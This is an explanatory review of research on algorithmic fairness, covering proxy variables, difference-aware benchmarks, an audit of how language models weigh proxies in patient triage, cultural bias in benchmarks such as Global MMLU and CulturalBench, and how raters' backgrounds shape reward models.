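Some inputs correlate with group membership and also predict the outcome. The case for barring them is that a ban on using race means little if a model can use postcodes instead. Fagan quotes the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions: "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies.

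Fagan sees only a limited case for a complete ban, covering inputs that almost perfectly reveal a protected attribute, such as attendance at a school where nearly all the pupils are of one race. Otherwise, he would compare models and, if two were equally accurate, prefer the one with less total proxy power. Lawmakers could also cap proxy power where doing so would reduce accuracy only slightly.

The opposing view is that an input should count in proportion to how well it predicts the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites an argument by Barocas and Selbst that criteria relevant to a decision are sometimes also reliable proxies for group membership, so withholding them makes decisions less accurate. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible,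 using protected attributes where they help, and then usually applying the same threshold to everyone. For instance, men generally pose a higher risk of future violence than women with comparable criminal records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate a woman's risk and lead a judge to treat her too harshly.

Excluding a proxy can also hurt the group that the proxy tracks. Suppose 100 patients have the same test results and 20 work in the quarry. The quarry workers have a 30 per cent chance of becoming seriously ill, and the others have a 10 per cent chance. A model given each patient's occupation ranks the quarry workers first. Without occupation, its best estimate for every patient is 14 per cent, and the quarry workers, most of whom belong to the minority, lose their priority. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about models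 that advise people with mistaken beliefs about groups. Excluding close proxies may widen disparities, because the predictions then contain less information about how the groups really differ.

An input can predict the outcome and still deserve little weight. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Neighbourhood predicts default, but relying on it alone lets the bank refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. The weight an input deserves therefore depends on what it adds to the other information. In a medical model, for example, a patient's postcode deserves less weight once the model has a measurement of the patient's lungs.

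The proportional rule also requires the model to predict the right outcome, and the health-care algorithm trained on costs did not. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk that minorities will reoffend, because police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same offence.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly an input is linked to group membership and then weakening that link, as a compromise between deleting the input and leaving it unchanged. The measurement deliberately doesn't use the outcome being predicted, so it applies to any prediction task but can't show how much weight the input deserves in a particular one.

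### When a model should treat groups differently

In some decisions the group itself should affect the answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models recognize such cases, using eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of each set and treats both groups alike in the other half. Some questions are factual. For example, a US shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Others depend on values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

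The researchers used two scores. Let *A* be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, and *F* the number on which it singles one out when it should treat both alike. Then

DiffAware = *A* / 1,000

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *F*).

A model that always singled out a group, and chose the correct group whenever there was one, would score a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

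Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts that told models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation then denied it.

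In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They asked ten models, both newer and older, to decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. On the four sets of questions about values, this method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

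The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because many models switched to the opposite default. On questions about affirmative action, eight of the ten models judged different treatment warranted at least 96 per cent of the time, when it was warranted only 50 per cent of the time. DiffAware does not count those mistakes. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct decision or its opposite made little difference to their final answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can move the shortcut to an earlier step without removing it.

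People can also dispute the answer key. One set assumes that employers should make a greater effort to recruit groups underrepresented in an occupation, an assumption many people reject. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that match their own values. Even someone who accepts every answer learns only whether a group should matter, not how much.

### An audit with known weights

Wu and Xiao measured how much weight such a detail should get by simulating patients, which let them set exactly what each detail predicted. They gave every patient a hidden group, 0 or 1, that never appeared in a prompt. Each patient also had 6, 12 or 18 numeric fields with names such as "creatinine marker". Two-thirds of these were task fields, which always affected the patient's true risk. The rest were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in group 1. The researchers could choose how much the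 proxies added to true risk, including nothing at all.

A model had to pick which of two patients to treat first. In the main test, the prompt also contained 80 other patients with their risk scores, from which the model could work out which fields mattered. The 99 pairs ranged from near ties to clear differences. The target in each pair was the patient with the higher true risk.

To measure reliance, they replaced the target's proxy values with the values that the same patient would have had in group 0 and then in group 1. Everything else about the two patients stayed the same. They showed both versions with the target listed first and with the target listed second, to cancel out any preference for a position. Let *Z* be 1 if the model picks the target and 0 if it doesn't, with one subscript for the group and another for the position. Then

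reliance = 100 × (1/*n*) Σ [ (*Z*₁,first + *Z*₁,second)/2 − (*Z*₀,first + *Z*₀,second)/2 ],

where the sum runs over all *n* pairs. If a model always picks a target with group 1 values, but picks the same target with group 0 values only when it comes first, that pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A reliance of 20 means that switching the proxies from group 0 to group 1 values makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to pick the target.

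Wu and Xiao put each model and two references through the same replacements and compared the results. The first reference was the true rule, which always picks the patient at higher risk. The second was a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples that the language model saw. The regression started with the right general form of the rule and the right amount of noise, but had to estimate from the examples how much each field mattered, so it shows what a suitable statistical method could learn from them. If a model's reliance was clearly above a reference's, they called the difference excess, and if it was clearly below, they called it a shortfall.

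### Too much reliance and too little adjustment

The table shows reliance in percentage points when patients had 12 fields and the proxies had medical-sounding names.

| What the proxies add to true risk | Regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| A little | 4.0 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
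| More | 13.1 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Most | 23.2 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 29.8 | 31.8 |

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression gave them no weight on average, while the language models' reliance on them was 21 to 29 points. As the proxies became more predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points and the models' reliance hardly changed. In the bottom row, Sonnet almost exactly matches the regression. An auditor who tested only that case would conclude that Sonnet weighs the proxies correctly, even though it gives them much the same weight however predictive they are.

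Wu and Xiao calculated a tracking slope, the number of points a model's reliance on a detail rises for each one-point rise in the regression's. A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusts as much as the regression, and 0 that it doesn't adjust at all. The average for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.13. GPT's answers varied more between runs. When the researchers repeated its test twice and averaged the results, its slope was 0.28.

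This weakens the case for leaving predictive proxies in when the decision-maker is a language model. Corbett-Davies and Goel had in mind statistical models, which estimate each input's weight from data. The language models in this test did not reliably learn those weights from 80 examples, but they could apply weights they were given, at least in the simplest version of the task. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, Sonnet followed it and its reliance on the proxies fell to zero.

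### Ordered labels and field names

The models may have treated larger numbers as signs of greater need. Proxy values tended to be higher in group 1, so this would favour that group even if a model had no information that the group existed. Wu and Xiao tested this explanation by dividing each uninformative proxy into four ranges, labelled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The codes carry the same information but have no obvious order.

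All four models relied more on ordered levels than on codes. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with levels and −1.5 with codes, Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1, and GPT's was 7.3 and 2.0. DeepSeek's was 10.1 and 4.6, but that difference could be due to chance. Order can't fully explain the models' reliance, since Qwen's was still 10.1 points with codes, while the regression's was −5.

Field names also affected how much the models relied on the proxies. The researchers kept the numbers but replaced names such as "inflammation composite" with social ones such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score". When the models had no examples and the proxies predicted nothing, all four models relied on them less under the social names. Reliance fell by 6.6 points for DeepSeek, 9.1 for Qwen, 15.2 for GPT and 20.7 for Sonnet.

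The models may have relied less on proxies with social names because developers trained them to be cautious about social details, but the names also changed what the numbers seemed to mean. A high community health index suggests a healthy neighbourhood, whereas in this test's prompt, higher values meant greater severity. The lower reliance also did not always bring a model closer to the right weight. When the proxies did predict risk, Sonnet's reliance on those with social names was 10 to 12 points below the true rule, so it gave useful information too little weight. With 80 examples, Sonnet's reliance on uninformative proxies with social names returned to 18.6 points.

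### Real hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of diabetic patients from US hospitals. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The researchers fitted a risk rule to nine clinical fields and used the patient's insurer and admission source as proxies for race. They never showed the model a patient's race and used it only to replace the target patient's insurer and admission source with ones drawn from the pattern among clinically similar patients of the other racial group.

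These swaps changed Sonnet's choices by an average of 0.2 points across 1,200 pairs, and by 0.5 points among the 379 pairs in which the swap altered at least one detail. Neither detail has a natural order, so the result is consistent with the experiment on labels. But it is weak evidence that Sonnet ignores insurance, because for 1,158 of the 1,200 targets the swap did not move the patient into or out of the category that mattered in the next test. That category combined people who pay for themselves with those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

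In that test, the researchers changed the target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid in every pair and kept the admission source fixed. They also changed the risk rule so that Medicaid coverage did predict higher risk. Under the true rule, the change of insurer should have moved choices by 10.4 points. It moved Sonnet's choices in the right direction, but by 40.3 points, almost four times as much. The two tests differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show why one effect was so small and the other so large.

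### Why accuracy did not reveal the problem

Accuracy showed that the models were poor at the simulated task, but not which fields caused the errors. With 12 fields and uninformative proxies, Sonnet ranked 30 per cent of pairs wrongly, compared with 2 per cent for the regression. Accuracy measures only whether a model ranked the right patient first, and a model can make the same number of mistakes by misusing the task fields as by misusing the proxies. In one test with social names and no examples, all four models had error rates between 30 and 32 per cent, but their reliance on uninformative proxies ranged from −1.0 points for Sonnet to 15.7 for DeepSeek.

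Accuracy can improve when a model's behaviour hardly changes. As the proxies became more predictive, patients with high proxy values were at greater risk, so the correct ranking moved towards choices the models were already making. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 15 points between the top and bottom rows of the table. About 12 of those points remained when the researchers scored its top-row choices against the correct ranking for the bottom row.

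### Limits of the audit

The simulation is a simplified prediction task in which the proxies account for at most about a third of the variation in risk. It used only one set of social names, and the hospital test covered one model and one dataset. Sonnet's requests passed through software that added a fixed instruction the researchers couldn't see. This instruction was the same in every condition but might have interacted with the field names or labels. Results for individual conditions sometimes changed when the researchers collected new data, so they base their main conclusions on the pooled and repeated results.

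The regression has an advantage as a benchmark because its assumptions match how the researchers generated the risk scores. In a real hospital, nobody knows the true rule, so an auditor would have to defend the choice of outcome and statistical method. Wu and Xiao did not test people, so they can't say whether a nurse reading the same scores would also treat a higher number as a sign of greater need.

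## How do benchmarks carry cultural assumptions?

Wu and Xiao knew which answers were right because they had written the rule that set each simulated patient's risk. Most tests of AI models have no such rule. In a test of history, law or manners, somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers are correct, and that person's culture affects both decisions.

### The choices behind a benchmark

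MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its designers compiled it from English-language sources and included questions on US history, accounting and law, so it partly tests knowledge of the United States.

Culture can also enter later. Developers who want to test a model in Hindi have to write new questions or translate old ones, and translation can lose an idiom's meaning. An answer key may accept only one custom where people follow several. If a benchmark compares models with people, its designers choose which people to include. The designers also average the results, and a good average can hide a poor score in one language.

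### What MMLU requires people to know

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 professional and community annotators review the English originals. The annotators tagged questions that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English to answer correctly. At least three people reviewed each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them applied it. Questions with any of these tags were classed as culturally sensitive.

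Of the questions sampled, 792 (28 per cent) were culturally sensitive, few of them because of dialect. Among questions that needed knowledge of a single region, 64.5 per cent were about North America and 20.4 per cent about Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5 per cent were about Western culture, 4 per cent about South Asian culture and 1.1 per cent about African cultures. Nearly three-quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States.

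Annotators classed 442 of the 650 humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only 23 of the 950 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They classed all 50 questions in a subject called Moral Scenarios as culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to "moral standards in the US", though they disagreed more about this subject than about any other. The sample gave every subject equal weight, but the full test has many more questions in some subjects than in others, so its share of culturally sensitive questions may not be 28 per cent.

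### How the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each language, they ranked the models on the whole sample and on each type of question. The table shows how much the rankings by question type differed from the overall ranking, averaged across languages.

| Questions used | Changes in rank | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|
| Not culturally sensitive | 3.4 | 3.7 |
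| Culturally sensitive | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Rankings in Chinese and Hindi were among the most affected. Models that tended to rise on culturally sensitive questions included the Aya Expanse and Command R families, both made by Cohere, whose research lab led the study.

Some of the contrast in the table comes from the sizes of the two sets of questions. Questions that are not culturally sensitive make up 72 per cent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The culturally sensitive set is smaller, so chance affects its rankings more. More than half of it comes from the humanities, so a model could rise in that ranking because it is good at philosophy. The choice of questions clearly affects the rankings, but the table doesn't show how much of the movement is due to culture.

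The subject mix also affected the scores. On the human translations, models did better on the culturally sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the high share of humanities and social science questions among them. They built a smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 questions of each type in every language, on which models did worse on the culturally sensitive questions.

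A simple example shows how two models can swap places. Suppose that model A answers 90 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly and 70 per cent of the culturally sensitive ones, while model B answers 84 and 82 per cent correctly. If a share *s* of the test is culturally sensitive, their scores are

A = 90 − 20*s*

B = 84 − 2*s*.

The scores are equal when *s* is one-third.

| Culturally sensitive share | Model A | Model B | Leader |
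|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0 | 83.8 | A |
| 28%, as in the MMLU sample | 84.4 | 83.4 | A |
| 50%, as in the Lite version | 80.0 | 83.0 | B |

Both models are the same in every row. The last row doesn't show that B is the better choice for users in Jakarta, because most of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions are about the United States and Europe, and B may simply know more about those places.

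### Translating a test and making it relevant

Global MMLU contains all 14,000 questions in 42 languages, including English. Singh and colleagues began with Google Translate, partly because language models tend to favour their own output, so using one to translate the questions could have biased the results. Professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers corrected parts of 11 others. Ten more versions came from a professional translation that OpenAI had released, and 16 remained machine translations. The reviewers changed 36.9 per cent of the machine-translated questions they checked, which suggests that the 16 unreviewed versions contain many flaws.

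Better translation makes a question clearer but doesn't change what it is about. A question on US law still tests knowledge of US law after it has been translated perfectly into Swahili. A lawyer in Tanzania who speaks excellent Swahili and knows Tanzanian law thoroughly might get it wrong, and a model that gets it right may be no use to her. To make the test relevant, someone who knows Tanzanian law would have to write a different question.

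Replacing translated questions with local ones makes it harder to compare a model's performance across languages. When a model answers the same questions in English and Swahili, a lower Swahili score suggests that it handles Swahili less well, provided the translation is good. If the questions also differ, the Swahili set may just be harder. Local questions are still better for finding out whether the model knows what its users need.

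Developers still use the translated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes results on Global MMLU and MILU, a test in Indian languages that draws on exams held in India. Earlier that year, Anthropic added multilingual tests to its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare accuracy in English with accuracy in languages that have little training text.

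Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 93.2 per cent, ahead of two other Gemini 3 models with 92.7 and 92.2 per cent. LLM Stats ranks Claude Mythos Preview first of 45 models on OpenAI's translation of MMLU, with 92.7 per cent.

Averages this high can still hide a weakness. If both types of question have equal weight, a model could average 93.2 per cent by scoring 98.2 on the ordinary questions and 88.2 on the culturally sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

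### Tests written from local knowledge

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) draws on what people know about the places where they grew up. Contributors described everyday customs, such as reserving a seat with a packet of tissues in Singapore. An AI assistant turned each description into a multiple-choice question, which the contributor revised until a chatbot answered it incorrectly. Five people from the relevant country or region then checked each of the 2,486 questions and could choose more than one answer. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,227 questions about 45 countries and regions.

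The best of the 30 models tested in 2024 scored 88 per cent, close to the human score of 92.4 per cent. But the multiple-choice options contained clues to the answers. A program that never saw the question could score 40 per cent by picking the option closest in meaning to the name of the culture, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

Chiu and colleagues therefore made a harder version in which models judged each of the four options true or false. GPT-4o did best of the models with 61.5 per cent and the weakest scored 21.4 per cent, while people scored 92.6 per cent. Models had particular trouble with questions that had several right answers. For example, a model might accept that Chinese people eat with chopsticks but deny that they also use spoons. Models also did worse on questions about South America and the Middle East than on those about North America.

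A model has to judge all four options correctly to get credit for a question, so one that judged 89 per cent of options correctly would score only about 63 per cent if its errors were independent. The contributors also looked for questions that fooled a chatbot, so the scores understate how often models were right about ordinary customs. The human score of 92.6 per cent combines people who each answered about their own region, and few individuals could match it across all 45 regions.

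### Do these tests reduce culture to trivia?

Anthropologists generally regard culture as something people practise, argue over and change, which a list of national customs can't capture. On this basis, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, criticize 20 benchmarks and identify six recurring flaws:

- Questions or annotations come from online platforms whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban.
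- Countries stand in for cultures. One test puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.
- A few annotators speak for a whole group.
- Survey scales replace moral reasoning.
- The majority's answer becomes the correct one, even where people disagree.
- Questions leave out the situation that gives a custom its meaning.

CulturalBench shows how hard some of these flaws are to avoid. It requires four of five people to agree on an answer, which makes the answer key more reliable but also removes customs on which people in the same country differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't list CulturalBench among the tests that assume consensus or treat countries as cultures. That classification is open to dispute, because the benchmark's designers recruited people by nationality and dropped questions without broad agreement.

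The article recommends setting questions in realistic situations, giving communities a larger role in writing and checking them, and recording disagreement in answer keys. It also calls for social scientists to help lead the work from the start. These proposals are reasonable, but the article argues from a hand-picked set of tests and does not show that the changes would alter which models do well.

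*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) supports the distinction between knowing facts about a culture and using them well. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, and told it to avoid clichés. The prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and each combination of topic and country setting was run 20 times. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 used the same image from Hindu philosophy, a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it into the sky. Most of the Chinese ones used a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A model that produces these images would probably recognize them in a multiple-choice test, yet it gave users almost nothing else.

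Chang, Qu and Li also tested whether metaphors from prompts that named no country were closer in meaning to the American metaphors than to those for the other four countries. They were closer to the American ones in six of 20 comparisons and to the other country's in two, with no significant difference in the remaining 12. This is modest evidence of a tendency to default to American ideas, and it comes from one model writing in English.

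The objection about trivia matters most when a model does well, because a model that knows how people in Singapore reserve a seat may still handle a real disagreement between Singaporeans badly. A wrong answer shows that the model lacks a piece of local knowledge, even if anthropologists object to the question.

### Cultural stand-ins in tests of image models

Image generators raise the same problem, because culture is hard to measure in a picture. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI. Many did not define culture and measured a more convenient proxy instead. These proxies were demographic (such as nationality or skin tone), material (such as food, clothing and landmarks) or non-material (such as festivals and rituals). Demographic proxies were the most common, and few studies combined all three kinds.

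In an automated test, software typically checks many generated images for expected features. An image of a birthday party in Uganda might pass because it shows the right food and clothes, but still look wrong to a Ugandan. Human ratings do not easily solve this, since one of the reviewed studies found them unreliable and hard to repeat.

Kiden and colleagues had planned to turn their list of stand-ins into a benchmark, but changed their plan after three workshops with 34 people from various countries. Specialists in cultural studies at the workshops warned against a universal test. Participants also noticed things that a checklist would miss. Requests for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. Participants disagreed about an image of children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected daily life in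 rural Africa, while a British participant objected that the children looked regimented compared with those in an image generated from a prompt that named no place.

The method relies on people judging images of their own culture. Before seeing any images, each evaluator writes a short statement about their background and notes what a picture should and should not contain. The evaluator then generates at least three images per model from a fixed prompt and assesses each against those notes. Two or three other people from the same culture do the same, and the group discusses where they agree and disagree.

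This approach is better at explaining why an image seems wrong, and it preserves disagreement that an average would remove. But it is slow, and the results depend on who takes part, as they do when raters help train a model. Most workshop participants considered themselves experts, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and referrals. The sample prompt also specifies a person in the evaluator's country, so the method still partly treats countries as cultures.

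### Which people are the "human" baseline?

Some benchmarks have no answer key and instead compare models' behaviour with people's. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had 12 small open-weight models play games from experimental economics and compared their choices with published human results. In August 2026, before running the models, he set how close each average had to be to the human result to count as a match.

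One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Models were compared with the average human offer across many experiments, which was 40 points. A model counted as matching humans if its average offer was within 5 points of that, after allowing for sampling error, and only one of the 12 models did.

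Bin Tareaf cautions that participants in the underlying experiments were overwhelmingly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and mostly took part at universities in Europe, North America and Israel. Studies in other societies have found substantial differences in how much people offer and which offers they reject. A model's failure to match the 40-point average therefore doesn't show that it behaves unlike people in general.

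The choice of population could reverse the result. Suppose people in another society offer 50 points on average. Six of the models in Bin Tareaf's results made average offers between 49 and 51 points, so they would count as human-like by that standard, and the one model that passed would fail. The label "human" hides this choice unless the benchmark also states where the people came from.

The choice of human baseline affects some conclusions less than others. In another game, where players can contribute to a shared fund, people typically contribute less as the rounds go on, but seven of the 11 models with complete data contributed more by the end. Using a different population as the baseline might change the exact target, but an opposite trend is harder to explain by that choice alone.

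### Differential item functioning

Singh and colleagues relied on annotators to decide which questions needed local knowledge. Educational testers also have a statistical method, differential item functioning, which compares people of equal overall ability to find questions that favour one group. If people from two groups have the same total scores but perform differently on one question, that question probably depends on something the rest of the test does not measure.

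Suppose American and Kenyan students take a general-knowledge test that includes a question about the rules of American football. A researcher divides the students into two bands by total score.

| Total score | American students correct | Kenyan students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A common measure, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, combines the bands:

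odds ratio = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*).

In each band, *A* and *B* are the numbers of American students who got the question right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the corresponding numbers for Kenyan students, and *N* is the total. Here the ratio is (21 + 13.5) / (6 + 3.5), or about 3.6. Among students with similar total scores, the odds of a correct answer are about 3.6 times as high for Americans as for Kenyans. A ratio of 1 would mean the question favours neither group.

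Comparing overall success rates could mislead, because if the American sample had contained more high scorers, it would have done better even on a neutral question. Comparing students within each score band removes that difference.

The method needs each person's group and their answer to every question, usually for at least a couple of hundred people per group. It also needs a fair measure of overall ability, which is hard to get because the total score comes from the same test. If many of the questions favour Americans, a Kenyan student needs more ability than an American to reach the same total. The method may then miss questions that favour Americans by a typical amount and wrongly flag neutral ones as favouring Kenyans. With a test like MMLU, a researcher could reduce this problem by matching people by their scores on the questions that are not culturally sensitive.

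A flagged question isn't necessarily unfair. An exam for American lawyers should favour people who know American law, but test designers can't decide from the statistics whether a general test should include questions about it.

Educational testers have long used differential item functioning to check translated exams. The method is harder to apply to AI benchmarks because the test takers are usually models, and the 14 models in the Global MMLU study would be far too few. Some education researchers have compared people with chatbots on the same exam, which can reveal questions that are unusually hard for one or the other. To find questions that favour one culture, researchers would need to give the benchmark to people from several countries. This would be a huge task with 14,000 questions, but Global MMLU Lite has only 400 in each language, which would be realistic.

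## Whose preferences do raters and reward models pass on?

People can at least read a benchmark's answer key and dispute it. Open-ended requests, such as for advice on settling a quarrel at work, have no key, so developers ask raters which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model on the choices. The raters' backgrounds are usually missing from the data.

### From a choice to a score

The reward model predicts a rater's choice from the rewards of the two answers, using the formula given earlier (the Bradley-Terry model):

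*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A in a share *p* of comparisons, the best-fitting lead for A is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a user asks how to tell a colleague that his report is poor. Answer A recommends saying so bluntly, and answer B recommends softening the criticism with praise. Four-fifths of the raters belong to a group whose members choose A 75 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a group whose members choose it 25 per cent of the time.

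| Source of the choices | Share for A | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group only | 75% | 1.10 |
| Smaller group only | 25% | −1.10 |
| Both groups, 80:20 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Both groups, 50:50 | 50% | 0 |
| Both groups, 80:20, majority vote of five raters | 76% | 1.18 |

The pooled reward model scores A 0.62 points above B for every user, even though the smaller group mostly prefers B. The records don't include the raters' group, so there is no group column to delete, and the model learns only that raters tend to prefer blunt advice.

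When two groups of raters clearly favour different answers, recruiting equal numbers from each satisfies neither group, because the reward model treats the two answers as equally good. Majority voting, a common way to reduce noise, makes matters worse for the smaller group. With five raters per comparison, it gives answer A, the larger group's favourite, a bigger lead than if only the larger group had rated the answers and each choice had been counted individually.

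In the last step, developers train the language model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β).

Suppose the model originally gave each answer half the time. With β = 1, it gives A 65 per cent of the time after training, which matches the raters' pooled choices. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, it gives A 96 per cent of the time, even though 35 per cent of the raters' choices were for the other answer.

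Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same kind of average for changes in a rater's state, such as stress after hours of disturbing material. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure.) They point out that averaging doesn't remove a shift in one direction, even if the raters work independently. More ratings then make the estimate more precise but no more neutral. They present the effect of stress as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but the arithmetic applies equally to groups.

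Reward models can also exaggerate a slight preference in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness. Across five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These features concern style, not social groups, but a group's writing habits could affect a reward model's scores in the same way.

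### Do raters' backgrounds affect their choices?

The worked example assumes that groups disagree, and some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from research on toxic language. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people.

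Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative raters (−0.37). Both groups were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The raters' race mattered less, with Black raters giving the prejudiced posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters giving them 3.59. A developer who balanced raters by race alone could still end up with a group with lopsided attitudes.

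In a follow-up closer to ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings. Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

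Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected a broader kind of preference than toxicity labels from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots. Two were on any subject, two on something important to the participant and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. The dataset covers 21 models and contains 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the rater's profile.

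Before the conversations, participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely above and below that. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for preferring a particular answer, so surveying people about what they want from AI is a poor substitute for observing which answers they choose.

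People from different backgrounds raised somewhat different topics, and a group that rarely raises a subject has little influence on how a reward model scores answers about it.

PRISM is much more varied than a typical pool of raters, but its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only the UK and US samples, of 300 people each, were matched to census figures. The conversations date from late 2023, and researchers have been slow to replace them. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fitting models to individual users, used the same dataset because few others have the necessary detail.

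### When groups give similar answers

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment on everyday advice, found much less difference between groups. Ten people judged each of its 2,262 dilemmas, which had two possible actions. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does must decide whether to admit it, and nine of the ten raters favoured hiding the fear.

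The 550 raters chose the more empathetic action at almost the same rate whatever their nationality or gender.

| Raters | Share choosing the empathetic action |
|---|---|
| England | 42% |
| United States | 42% |
| Other nationalities | 42% |
| Women | 41% |
| Men | 43% |
| Aged 18–34 | 47% |
| Aged 35 and over | 41 to 42%, depending on age band |

Differences were also small for assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions, at no more than five points between any two age bands or nationalities.

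This is good evidence against assuming that every preference dataset contains a hidden demographic divide. But the rates are averages over many dilemmas, so two groups could choose opposite actions in every dilemma and still choose the empathetic one equally often overall. Only about 7 per cent of the ratings came from people outside England and the United States. The breakdown also did not cover race, religion or politics, so it can't contradict what Sap and colleagues found about attitudes.

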